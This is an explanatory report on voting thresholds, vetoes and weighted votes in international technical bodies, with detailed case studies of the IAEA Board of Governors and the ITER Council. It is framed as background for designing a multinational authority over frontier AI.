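# Voting weights and vetoes in international technical oversight bodies

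## Five international bodies and the ways they decide

International technical bodies are organisations through which governments jointly manage a specialised matter, such as inspecting nuclear plants, tracking epidemics or building a particle accelerator. The earliest ones required all members to agree on decisions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey by a research organisation, describes how this changed. Technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to decide by majority, because full agreement was impractical and their authority was narrow. The experts who staffed them also accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. After the First World War, some commodity organisations gave their members unequal numbers of votes, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and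 the World Bank did the same at the end of the Second World War.

Decision rules come under the most strain when a body includes *rival powers*, meaning states that treat one another as strategic competitors, such as the United States and either China or the Soviet Union (later Russia). A government that expects its competitor to outvote it may refuse to join, withhold money, ignore decisions or walk out. Anyone designing a multinational authority over *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) faces the same difficulty. Forethought compiled its survey for a series on whether governments should develop advanced AI together.

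### The five bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its members, about 180 states, meet once a year in the General Conference, while a smaller Board of Governors takes most of the decisions that rival states dispute. The Board has grown from 23 members to 35, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a study summary from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). It approves safeguards agreements, which give inspectors access to a country's nuclear sites, and appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the IAEA in 1957 and the People's Republic of China joined in 1984. The United States, Russia and China all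 have seats on the Board.

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948 and based in Geneva, coordinates responses to disease, sets health standards and gives countries technical help. Nearly every state has belonged to it. The World Health Assembly, in which each member state has a seat, decides on policy and budget. American, Soviet and Chinese delegates have all sat there. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the WHO.

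CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, was founded in 1954. It has about 25 member states, nearly all of them European, whose delegates govern it through the CERN Council. The United States and the Soviet Union never joined as full members. The United States is an observer, and Russia was one until the Council suspended its status in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They govern it through the ITER Council under an agreement that took effect in 2007. It is unusual among joint scientific projects of recent decades in that the United States, Russia and China are all owners.

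The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses, so that a web address leads to the same place everywhere. It is a California non-profit corporation founded in 1998 and has no member states. Its Board of Directors makes the decisions, and governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, advise it through a Governmental Advisory Committee.

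| Body | Task | Members | Deciding organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear inspections, safety standards, technical help | About 180 states | Board of Governors (35 states), with the General Conference of all members |
| WHO | Health standards, response to epidemics | Nearly all states; the United States gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 | World Health Assembly |
| CERN | Particle physics laboratory | About 25 states, nearly all European | CERN Council |
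| ITER | Experimental fusion reactor | China, EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, United States | ITER Council |
| ICANN | Internet names and addresses | No member states; governments advise | Board of Directors |

The table includes three kinds of organisation, and losing a vote has different consequences in each. The IAEA and the WHO check or advise on how their members behave, so a government may have to argue over a finding against its own country. CERN and ITER are joint projects whose members pay for a machine, and a member that loses a vote can withhold the money or parts it owes. At ICANN, no government casts a deciding vote, and the dispute is over how hard it is for the corporation to disregard governments' advice.

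### Thresholds, vetoes and weights

A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes cast. The UN General Assembly uses this rule for ordinary resolutions. A *supermajority* is any threshold above a simple majority and below unanimity. For example, the IAEA's budget needs two-thirds of those present and voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions*.

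A rule that sets a voting threshold as a fraction must also specify what it is a fraction of. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, examines rules that require a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. If 12 members of a 35-seat board abstain and 23 vote, a two-thirds majority of the votes cast requires 16 votes. Two-thirds of the whole board is 24, which the 23 voters cannot reach even if they all agree, so under that rule abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

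*Unanimity* means that every member must agree, as the member governments of the European Union must on tax. *Consensus*, the normal practice of the World Trade Organization (WTO), means that a proposal is adopted without a vote because no member states an objection. One determined opponent can stop a decision under either rule, but consensus allows a government that dislikes a proposal to let it through by staying silent, which diplomats often find easier than voting in favour.

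A *veto* is one member's power to stop a decision alone. Under a unanimity rule every member has a veto, while in the UN Security Council only the five permanent members do. Where nobody has a veto, opponents need a *blocking minority*, a group just large enough to stop a decision together. If all 35 IAEA governors vote on a budget, 24 must support it, so 12 opponents can block it.

Under *weighted voting*, members cast different numbers of votes, usually in line with what they pay or the size of their economies. At the World Bank, votes largely follow shareholdings. A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its *voting power*, which means how often its vote decides the outcome. In the Council of Ministers of the original European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A measure needed 12 of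 the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could decide the outcome only if the other countries' votes in favour came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, despite holding 6 per cent of the votes. A minority share can also give a member a veto. At the IMF, some decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone with just over 15 per cent.

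### Ease of decision against the risk of being outvoted

The choice among these rules depends on a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs, described in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014). Decision costs are the time, bargaining and missed opportunities involved in assembling enough votes. Exploitation costs are the losses members suffer when others outvote them. Raising the threshold increases decision costs, because more states must agree, and reduces exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted.

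Suppose each member of a seven-member council has an 80 per cent chance of favouring any given proposal, independently of the others. If four votes suffice, 97 per cent of proposals pass, and any one member is outvoted on 18 per cent of all proposals. With five votes required, the figures are 85 and 13 per cent; with six, 58 and 5 per cent. Under unanimity no member can be outvoted, but only 21 per cent of proposals pass. The step from six votes to seven therefore causes the largest drop in the pass rate, 37 percentage points, while reducing each member's risk of being outvoted by only 5 points. Real councils that contain rivals do worse than this because rivals' opinions are not independent; if two members always take opposite sides, no proposal can pass under unanimity.

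The trade-off affects who joins as well as what passes. A government deciding whether to join cannot foresee every future vote, so a high threshold serves as a kind of insurance. At the Security Council, according to Forethought, the great powers insisted on a veto, and the small countries insisted on a threshold high enough that the great powers would also need some small countries' votes. Both got what they wanted, and as a result the council very often cannot act.

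Posner and Sykes do not think any existing system handles the trade-off well, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than great-power politics. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that a minority with a lot at stake can outvote a majority with only a mild preference. They concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon.

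Their account leaves open why an outvoted government would obey. The economists Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, start from that question. In their model *N* governments consider a joint action that works only if all of them take part. Each gains a benefit *B* if it works. Taking part costs a supporter θ<sub>L</sub>, which is less than *B*, and costs an opponent θ<sub>H</sub>, which is more. The group as a whole gains whenever the number of supporters is at least

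*N* × (θ<sub>H</sub> − *B*) / (θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>).

In the example, an action gives each of two members a benefit of 1 but costs one of them 0.5 and the other 1.2. One supporter is enough to make the action worthwhile, because that member gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.2, leaving them 0.3 better off together. With ten members and the same costs, three supporters would be enough. If the opponents' cost were 1.8, seven would be needed, so the best threshold depends on how much a decision hurts those who lose.

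All this assumes that outvoted governments take part. No court or police force can make a sovereign government do so, and the opponent in the example saves 0.2 by refusing. It will comply only if it expects to gain more than that from keeping the organisation going. Maggi and Morelli conclude that majority rule lasts only where governments put enough weight on the future. Where they put too little weight on it, unanimity is the best rule available, because it never requires a government to act against its own interest. In between, the best arrangement is unanimity for high-stakes matters and majority rule for low-stakes ones. Maggi and Morelli also find that members with similar preferences can sustain majority rule more easily, though one might expect such members to be better suited to unanimity.

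Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to bodies whose members are rivals. First, it assumes that an action fails unless every member takes part. This fits ITER, where each member builds components that the machine needs, better than the WHO, whose health advice is useful even if some countries ignore it. Second, it assumes that governments choose their voting rule without knowing which side of future disputes they will be on, but the United States and China often do know. A government that expects to lose most votes has little future gain to offset a loss today, so majority rule among rivals is harder to sustain than the model implies.

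A high threshold is only one form of protection. Forethought notes that powerful states accepted equal votes in the UN General Assembly after making sure its resolutions would not bind them. A right to leave can also substitute for a blocking vote. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join organisations in which others can outvote them when the right to leave freely protects them against later policy changes. A credible threat to leave also strengthens a government's bargaining position inside the organisation, as The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues of weak states in general.

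### What happens when nobody decides

The *default* is what happens if a body reaches no decision. It matters as much as the threshold because it determines who gains from deadlock. If a budget vote fails, for instance, an organisation may carry on with last year's budget or run out of money, depending on its rules. A member that wants a smaller organisation will bargain much harder if the money would run out.

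The WTO's members normally act by consensus, so one objector can stop a proposal. For rulings in trade disputes they reversed this default, so a ruling takes effect unless there is a consensus against it. Rejection is close to impossible because the winning country would have to join that consensus. However, appointments to the WTO's appeal court still required ordinary consensus, and the United States withheld its agreement until, from December 2019, the court had too few judges to sit. A losing country could then stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that could not hear the case.

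Under a *green-light rule*, an inspection needs a vote to start. Under a *red-light rule*, it goes ahead unless a vote stops it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, has a green-light rule. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve an on-site inspection, so 22 can prevent one by not voting for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule for inspections that one state demands of another. Stopping one takes three-quarters of a 41-member council, or 31 votes, so 11 members can let it proceed by not voting against it. Because both treaties require more than a simple majority, a deadlocked council prevents an inspection under the test-ban treaty but allows it under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

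Failure to reach a decision does little harm when existing arrangements continue by default. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted in *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The failure was a sign of how badly the members were getting on, but inspectors kept their right of access because they work under safeguards agreements already in force.

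### Four tests of commitment

A decision rule can look fair on paper and still fail to keep rival states committed. *Commitment* here means a state's record of joining a body, paying, complying with its decisions, and staying. A government may remain a member for decades while paying late, or pay in full while refusing inspectors. Joining dates are the easiest evidence to collect, and the IAEA's *List of Member States* gives them for every member. Evidence of compliance is the hardest to collect, because outsiders often cannot see it and a state may do what a decision requires for reasons of its own.

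Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, show that a good compliance record can mislead, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. They were answering a group of scholars, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. These scholars attributed breaches to vague texts, weak administrations and changed circumstances, and proposed help and consultation as the remedy. Downs and his co-authors accepted that states mostly comply but disputed what these scholars inferred from it.

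Downs and colleagues illustrate the point with two countries that each start from a tariff of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Perfect compliance with the shallow agreement would therefore not show whether the same two countries could keep a deep one. Downs and colleagues admit that depth is hard to measure, because it requires estimating what states would have done without the treaty.

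The same reasoning applies even more strongly to staying. It is easy to remain in a body that never makes decisions that hurt its members, and a government can keep its seat for the prestige, the information or the chance to obstruct. Long membership is good evidence only if the body made a decision that hurt a member and that member kept paying and complying. North Korea did not meet this standard in the IAEA. It joined in 1974 and left in June 1994, within days of the Board's decision to suspend most technical assistance to it in a dispute over inspections.

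## Reserved seats: the IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA's founding treaty reserves seats on the Board of Governors for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, which gives the leading nuclear powers a permanent presence. The United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) have sat on the Board continuously since 1957. No state has a veto, and a majority can outvote the United States or Russia on any question.

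### How Article VI fills the seats

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which includes the production of source materials such as uranium. The Statute also lists eight areas of the world, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area not represented among the ten. At present the ten come from North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Far East, and the Middle East and South Asia. Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific each get an added member, which makes 13 designated seats.

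The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South East Asia and the Pacific and the Far East one each. Two more "floating" seats go to candidates from groups of neighbouring areas. Elected members serve for two years and cannot be re-elected for the next term, so 11 seats go to new members every September. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit.

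Every governor has one vote. Except on the budget, decisions need a simple majority, with at least 24 members present. If all 35 vote, 18 votes carry an ordinary decision, so the 22 elected members could outvote the 13 designated ones. A budget would need a two-thirds majority of 24 votes, so the elected members could not pass one alone, and any 12 designated members could block it.

*West Africa* (2026), a report in the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust, lists the Board's members for 2026–27. The designated members are those left after removing the 11 states elected in September 2026 and the 11 elected a year earlier (IAEA, 2025).

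| Area | Designated | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | None |
| Latin America | Argentina | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
| Africa | South Africa | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
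| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | China, Japan | Philippines |

NATO members hold 13 of these seats. Together with Australia, Japan and New Zealand, they hold 16, two short of a majority if everyone votes. Russia has no military ally on the Board.

The label "most advanced" is partly diplomatic. Belgium held a designated seat in 2024–25, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024), and the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the Netherlands in its place a year later. Italy, which has had no working nuclear power station since 1990, followed in 2026, so the three Western European states are evidently taking turns. Argentina and Brazil swapped a designated seat and an elected one in 2026, so both stayed on the Board. An expert group sought objective criteria for designation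 in the mid-1990s. According to VCDNP, its members largely agreed on what to count but not on how to weight each criterion.

Russia's seat is more secure than Italy's. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), delivered to the Board that June, the European Union called it unacceptable that a designated member was violating another member's territory, but it took note of the designations and did not try to stop them. Article VI would have given it little basis for doing so, since designation depends on a state's technology and not its conduct. If the Board left Russia out of the first ten, it would still have to designate the most advanced state in Eastern Europe, which is Russia. The rule protects a seat less when two states in one area have comparable claims. In 1977 the Board designated Egypt as the African member instead of South Africa, then under apartheid, which lost its seat but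 stayed in the agency.

### The bargain of 1955 and 1956

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953. The United States drafted a statute with seven other states, sent it to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and circulated it to 84 governments the following month. Twelve states began meeting in Washington in February 1956 to revise it. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, Portugal, South Africa and Czechoslovakia, the group's only Soviet ally.

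The American draft proposed 16 governors. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five to other leading producers and contributors, and six to states elected by the General Conference. Most of the twelve accepted reserved seats for the top contributors. The seats for producers were more contentious. VCDNP's archival study records objections from several governments that had sent comments. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt wanted states that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. Belgium, whose colony in the Congo was a major source of uranium, answered that without producers there would be no agency.

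Developing states objected to more than the allocation of seats. They expected to depend on the agency for nuclear material and know-how, while the countries that already had both would control its Board. India's delegate said this would recreate a colonial situation in the atomic age. India also suggested dividing the world into eight regions, and the final text adopted the idea with small changes.

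The twelve negotiating states settled on a Board of 23 seats. Five went to the most advanced states, five to the leading states in areas the first five did not represent, two to producers of source material, and one to a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the other ten. When 86 states met in New York in the autumn of 1956 to adopt the Statute, the negotiators defended this "delicate balance" against almost every change. The Philippines proposed making the three producer and supplier seats elected, but withdrew this for the sake of agreement. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for two guaranteed elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, but their proposal failed on a tied vote.

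Reserved seats made up 13 of the Board's original 23. There are still 13, but the Board now has 35 seats, so the reserved share has fallen from 57 to 37 per cent. Developing states lost the 1956 argument over reserved seats, but later enlargements made up for much of that loss.

### Soviet defeats and a seat for China

The Soviet Union accepted a Board on which it was heavily outnumbered. The United States and its treaty allies held 15 of the 23 seats on the first Board, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Romania held three. India, Egypt, Indonesia, Sweden and South Africa held the other five.

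The Soviet Union attacked this arrangement in 1961, when the Board was discussing two extra seats for under-represented regions. At the February meeting its delegation argued that socialist, capitalist and neutral countries should each have a third of the seats. In April it complained of an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed a similar three-way division for the leadership of the United Nations a few months earlier. On a Board of 24, the Soviet scheme would have given each camp eight votes. The West would have needed five neutral votes to pass an ordinary decision, and the Soviet camp would have needed one neutral vote to block a budget.

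The Soviet Union never submitted this as a formal amendment. It said it would vote for the modest alternative from Iraq and Mexico, which added two elected seats. Only Argentina's governor opposed that alternative. The amendment took effect in February 1963, but the voting habits behind the Soviet complaint persisted for a time. The conference that approved more seats for Africa and the Middle East in 1961 also declined to elect an African candidate, and India's governor blamed "an almost habitual majority". As a stopgap, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some governors called second-class membership.

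The Western and Soviet blocs openly disagreed over the next enlargement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, and many of them wanted a larger say in the body that would inspect them. By February 1970 a committee of the Board had eight competing plans. One, which grew out of an Italian proposal and had Western backing, led to a Board of 34 with 12 designated members. The Soviet Union preferred a Board of 31 and warned that upsetting the balance of 1956 might discourage states from joining the NPT. Of the 23 governors who commented, 20 supported the Western-backed plan, and only those from Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Soviet Union supported the Soviet one.

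At the General Conference, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut the number of seats for the "most advanced" members from nine to seven. The Conference approved the plan without that change by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, well above the 42 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. The Soviet Union stayed, and the new Board took office in 1973.

China's arrival in 1984 caused no such fight. The People's Republic expected a designated seat when it joined the agency, but there were only nine for the most advanced states, so designating China would have displaced another country. The Board recommended a tenth place, according to the VCDNP study, "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took its seat that year, although the amendment did not take legal effect until 1989 according to the IAEA's legal office, or 1990 according to VCDNP. Developing states had by then spent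 seven years asking for more elected seats without success, and they noticed the contrast. Adding a seat for one major power took nothing from any other state and set no awkward precedent, since few countries could make a similar claim.

### The amendment that never took effect

The campaign for more elected seats began in 1977. Africa then had 25 of the agency's 109 members (about 23 per cent) but 15 per cent of the Board's seats. States in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia waited on average more than nine years for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere. The United States and other industrial countries replied that a larger Board would be less efficient. In a 1987 paper, the United States argued that a Board of 44 members would find it harder to reach consensus and might behave more like a legislature than an executive.

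In 1985, Belgium said that no reform would have a chance unless it preserved a "blocking third" on the Board. In 1988, a working group tested six formulas for sharing out seats, including ones based on population, nuclear power capacity and payments to the agency, and concluded that no single factor would be enough.

In October 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. It is still not in force because it has met neither of its two conditions. The first is that two-thirds of all the agency's members must formally accept it. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. The number required rose faster, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, because the agency gained members. At those rates the amendment will never take effect. The enlargements of 1961 and 1970 also needed acceptance by two-thirds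 of members, and each reached it in under three years.

The second test requires a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas. The Board must adopt the list and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90 per cent of those voting. Four governors could therefore block it on a Board of 35, and 16 states could block it at a Conference where 150 vote. The threshold came out of a dispute over Israel. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab members that they could accept any solution that did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace. Slovenia then proposed the 90 per cent rule and a requirement that any area affected by a later change must agree to it. These safeguards made the 1999 vote possible, but they have also kept the list from being adopted. Noah Mayhew, who wrote the VCDNP study, asked several governments whether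 a draft existed. Some said that even the existence of a draft would be too sensitive, and others said that there were several.

Because there is no list, the area groups decide whom to admit and have no duty to admit anyone. A state that belongs to no group is ineligible for an elected seat. According to VCDNP, there were 17 of these "arealess" states in 2023 and 12 in September 2026. Kazakhstan, a major uranium producer, had tried to join a group for 30 years. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a Far East seat. The threat of a contested election led members to agree that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would enter the Far East group unless someone objected by November, and Kazakhstan got in. A proposal to make any group that ignored an application give up one elected seat for one term has attracted little support.

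### Consensus in the shadow of a vote

Governors prefer not to use the votes that Article VI gives them. The chair usually consults delegations in private, adjusts the text until nobody objects, and declares it adopted, a practice diplomats call the "spirit of Vienna". Unlike consensus in the WTO, this practice rests on habit, and any governor can ask for a vote, which needs at most 18 supporters to pass. An objector therefore has reason to settle for a change of wording. The majority also has reason to compromise, because the losing side can cite a recorded split as grounds for ignoring the decision.

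Consensus can also become an excuse for delay. In 1970 the Board sent five rival amendments to the General Conference without recommending any of them, and the Conference settled the matter by vote. Eight years later some states insisted that enlarging the Board further would require unanimity, and Senegal reminded them of the 1970 vote. But by 1997 the chair was treating consensus as a precondition for any solution. The Board relies on consensus least when it has to judge a particular state. In March 2022, for example, governors voted 26 to 2 to deplore Russia's actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites, with Russia and China against.

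### Whether reserved seats kept rivals in

The American walkout of 1982 is the clearest case of a state with a reserved seat suspending its participation. Israel had bombed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981. That year's General Conference ended technical assistance to Israel and decided to consider suspending its membership rights in 1982 unless it opened all its nuclear activities to safeguards. An American government document in the National Security Archive shows that Washington had already decided to leave the Conference and reassess its participation if Israel was suspended. According to a United Nations record, Iraq rejected the charge that it was politicising the agency and argued that Israel's attack had violated the Statute.

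The motion to suspend Israel (IAEA Conference record, 1982) needed a two-thirds majority and fell short. Israel's opponents then challenged its credentials, the papers that entitle a delegation to its seat, which a simple majority could reject. Iraq's delegate pointed out in the IAEA record that the committee examining the credentials had opposed accepting them by seven to six, yet Israel was on the list of approved delegations. The Conference narrowly rejected the credentials, and the American delegation walked out. According to a United Nations record, Hans Blix, the Director General, told the General Assembly that the United States had reduced its presence and stopped its payments while it reconsidered its position. The United States provided about a quarter of the regular budget.

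The United States returned in February 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member. Israel's credentials came up again at that year's Conference, and the IAEA record contains a warning that the United States would leave a second time if members rejected them. The Conference did not reject them.

The United States' reserved seat on the Board did not help it in this dispute, because it lost in the General Conference, where it had one vote among about 110. Its threat to leave and end its funding worked much as a veto would have. On the tests of commitment, the United States remained a member throughout but stopped paying for several months. It did so over the treatment of an ally, not because a rival had outvoted it on a nuclear question.

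North Korea never held a designated seat, so its departure in 1994 cannot show that such seats fail. It also doesn't show that they work, because Iran has no designated seat either and remained a member throughout the 20 years after the Board first referred its case to the Security Council in 2006. The Board referred Iran again in September 2026, according to Financial News' *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time* (2026).

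The Soviet record supports the claim better. Moscow lost the argument over the Board's composition in 1961 and again in 1970, had no veto, and stayed. But it had other strong reasons to stay. The NPT obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards, so the Board seldom decided anything about the Soviet Union's own programme. The Board did send inspectors into West Germany, which Moscow very much wanted. Enforcement belongs to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, membership required little that Moscow would not have done anyway. Since 2022, the Board has asked much more of Russia in its resolutions on Ukraine, including that it leave the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. Russia neither left the plant nor gave up its seat on the Board.

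## Weighted votes and unanimity: the ITER Council

Any member of the IAEA Board can be outvoted on any question. Article 6 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) gives each of ITER's seven members a veto over the largest questions, but members can be outvoted on most of the rest. The European Union holds its seat on the ITER Council through the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), its treaty body for nuclear matters.

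### What Article 6 requires

Article 6 gives the Council 26 lettered powers, 12 of which require unanimity. On the other 14, members must use their "best efforts to achieve consensus". If they fail, the Council holds a weighted vote. Some decisions also need the agreement of a particular member.

| Rule | Matters it covers |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | Appointing the Director-General; staff and financial regulations; management structure; the total budget; changes to cost shares; loans; compensation for damage; new members; cooperation with outsiders; amendments; policy on export controls; waivers of immunity |
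| Consensus, then a weighted vote | The annual budget and work plan; accounts; senior staff below the Director-General; auditors; technical documents; rules on intellectual property; land |
| As above, with Euratom's agreement | Anything that touches French law on nuclear safety, licensing, health, the environment or security |
| As above, with the consent of the members concerned | Moving the job of making a component from one member to another; setting up an ITER team on a member's territory |

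Any one of ITER's seven members can block an increase in the total budget when costs overrun, but it cannot alone block a year's spending within the total that all seven have already approved. Changes to the voting system also require unanimity, so no member can lose votes without consenting.

The last of the 26 powers combines waivers of immunity with "such other powers as may be necessary" for the Council's work. Read literally, this also requires unanimity for anything the negotiators did not foresee. The Agreement has no procedure for suspending a member, so a proposal to suspend one would probably need that member's own vote.

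Euratom's special veto exists because the reactor stands in France and has to obey French nuclear law. The Agreement calls France the "Host State" and Euratom the "Host Party", and only Euratom has a vote. The French regulator is not part of the Council. In early 2022 it withheld permission to start welding the reactor's vacuum vessel together, and the Council could not have granted that permission by any majority.

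### The weights

The Agreement requires the weights to reflect what members contribute, and leaves the numbers to the Council's Rules of Procedure. The European Commission gave the numbers in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), a request for EU governments to approve the Agreement. During construction, Euratom has three votes, the other six members have one each, and a decision needs six votes. Once the reactor operates, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia two each. A decision then needs 11 votes cast by at least four members.

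The Commission took these figures from a draft of the Rules of Procedure, which the negotiators had endorsed but could still refine. The adopted weights may therefore differ, although any change would have needed all seven members to agree. ITER's web page *Rules and regulations* covers staff, finance and intellectual property but not the Council's procedure.

Euratom pays 45 per cent of ITER's construction cost but has only a third of the votes. The members divided the cost into 11 equal parts, of which Euratom pays five and each of the others one. They also agreed on a possible reserve of a further tenth of the estimated cost, which the Council can release only by unanimity. Euratom pays 34 per cent of the operating cost, Japan and the United States 13 per cent each, and the other four members 10 per cent each. Votes are tied to payments, as they are at the IMF, but the negotiators deliberately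 stopped the largest payer from dominating.

Both thresholds are fixed numbers of votes in favour, whoever attends, which makes them absolute rules of the kind Vermeule examined.

### How often each vote decides

Two standard indices measure voting power. The *Banzhaf index* counts a member's *swings*, which are the combinations of yes and no votes among the other members in which the proposal passes if that member votes yes and fails if it votes no. Dividing a member's swings by the total for all members gives its normalised index. The *Shapley–Shubik index* supposes that members join a coalition one at a time, and measures the share of all possible orders in which a given member's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

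The results below are original calculations from the weights in the Commission's memorandum. For each member, the other six can vote in 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, ways.

During construction, a proposal passes if Euratom and any three others support it, or if all six others support it without Euratom. Euratom's vote is decisive when three, four or five of the others are in favour, which happens in 20 + 15 + 6 = 41 combinations. Each other member's vote is decisive in 11 combinations, 10 in which Euratom and exactly two of the remaining five members are in favour, and one in which Euratom is against and all five are in favour. The total for all seven members is 41 + 6 × 11 = 107, so Euratom's normalised Banzhaf index is 41/107, or 38.3 per cent, and each other member's is 10.3 per cent.

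Under the Shapley–Shubik index, Euratom is decisive if it joins fourth, fifth or sixth. It is equally likely to join in any of the seven positions, so its index is 3/7, or 42.9 per cent. The other six members split the remaining 4/7 equally, so each has 2/21, or 9.5 per cent.

Under the weights for operation, a proposal passes with Euratom and any three other members, or with any five of the six others. Euratom and any three others have at least 12 votes, which is enough. The other six have 14 votes together. Without any one of them, the rest still have at least 11, which is also enough, but without two they have at most 10, which is too few. Euratom has 20 + 15 = 35 swings. Each other member has 10 swings when Euratom is in favour and five when it is against, for a total of 15. The seven members have 125 swings in all.

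| Phase and member | Share of cost | Share of votes | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction: Euratom | 45.5% | 33.3% | 38.3% | 42.9% |
| Construction: each other member | 9.1% | 11.1% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Operation: Euratom | 34% | 30% | 28% | 28.6% |
| Operation: Japan, United States (each) | 13% | 15% | 12% | 11.9% |
| Operation: China, India, South Korea, Russia (each) | 10% | 10% | 12% | 11.9% |

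Japan and the United States pay more than India or Russia during operation and have one more vote each, but the extra vote adds nothing to their power because a decision needs the support of four members. Without that rule, Euratom, Japan and any one other member could pass a decision together, because they would have at least 11 votes. The Banzhaf figures would then be 37.9 per cent for Euratom, 13.8 per cent each for Japan and the United States, and 8.6 per cent each for the other four. The four-member rule therefore moves power from the three largest payers to the four smallest.

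Proposals also pass far more easily under weighted voting than under unanimity. If each member again has an 80 per cent chance of favouring any proposal, 84 per cent of proposals pass under the construction weights, against 21 per cent under unanimity. Five per cent of all proposals pass despite Euratom's opposition, and 15 per cent pass despite the opposition of each other member. Under the operation weights, 92 per cent of proposals pass, and these shares rise to 13 per cent for Euratom and 16 per cent for each other member.

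These figures assume that members vote independently, but rival powers often vote in groups. If Euratom, Japan, South Korea and the United States always voted together, they would have six votes during construction and 14 during operation, enough to pass anything that did not need unanimity. China, India and Russia would then have no voting power. The United States, Russia and China could not block a decision together, because Euratom, India, Japan and South Korea also have enough votes to pass it in both phases. The list of matters that need unanimity therefore protects Russia and China better than their weighted votes do.

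Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the weighted vote matters day to day. According to ITER's *Governance*, the Council normally meets twice a year and issues a press release afterwards. These releases mostly report what the members agreed. As on the IAEA Board, the possibility of a vote may encourage a dissatisfied member to accept a compromise.

### How the members joined

The idea of a joint fusion reactor came out of the 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States, Russia, Japan and Euratom then designed the machine together. The United States pulled out at the end of the 1990s, after Congress objected to the cost. The others carried on with a smaller, cheaper design.

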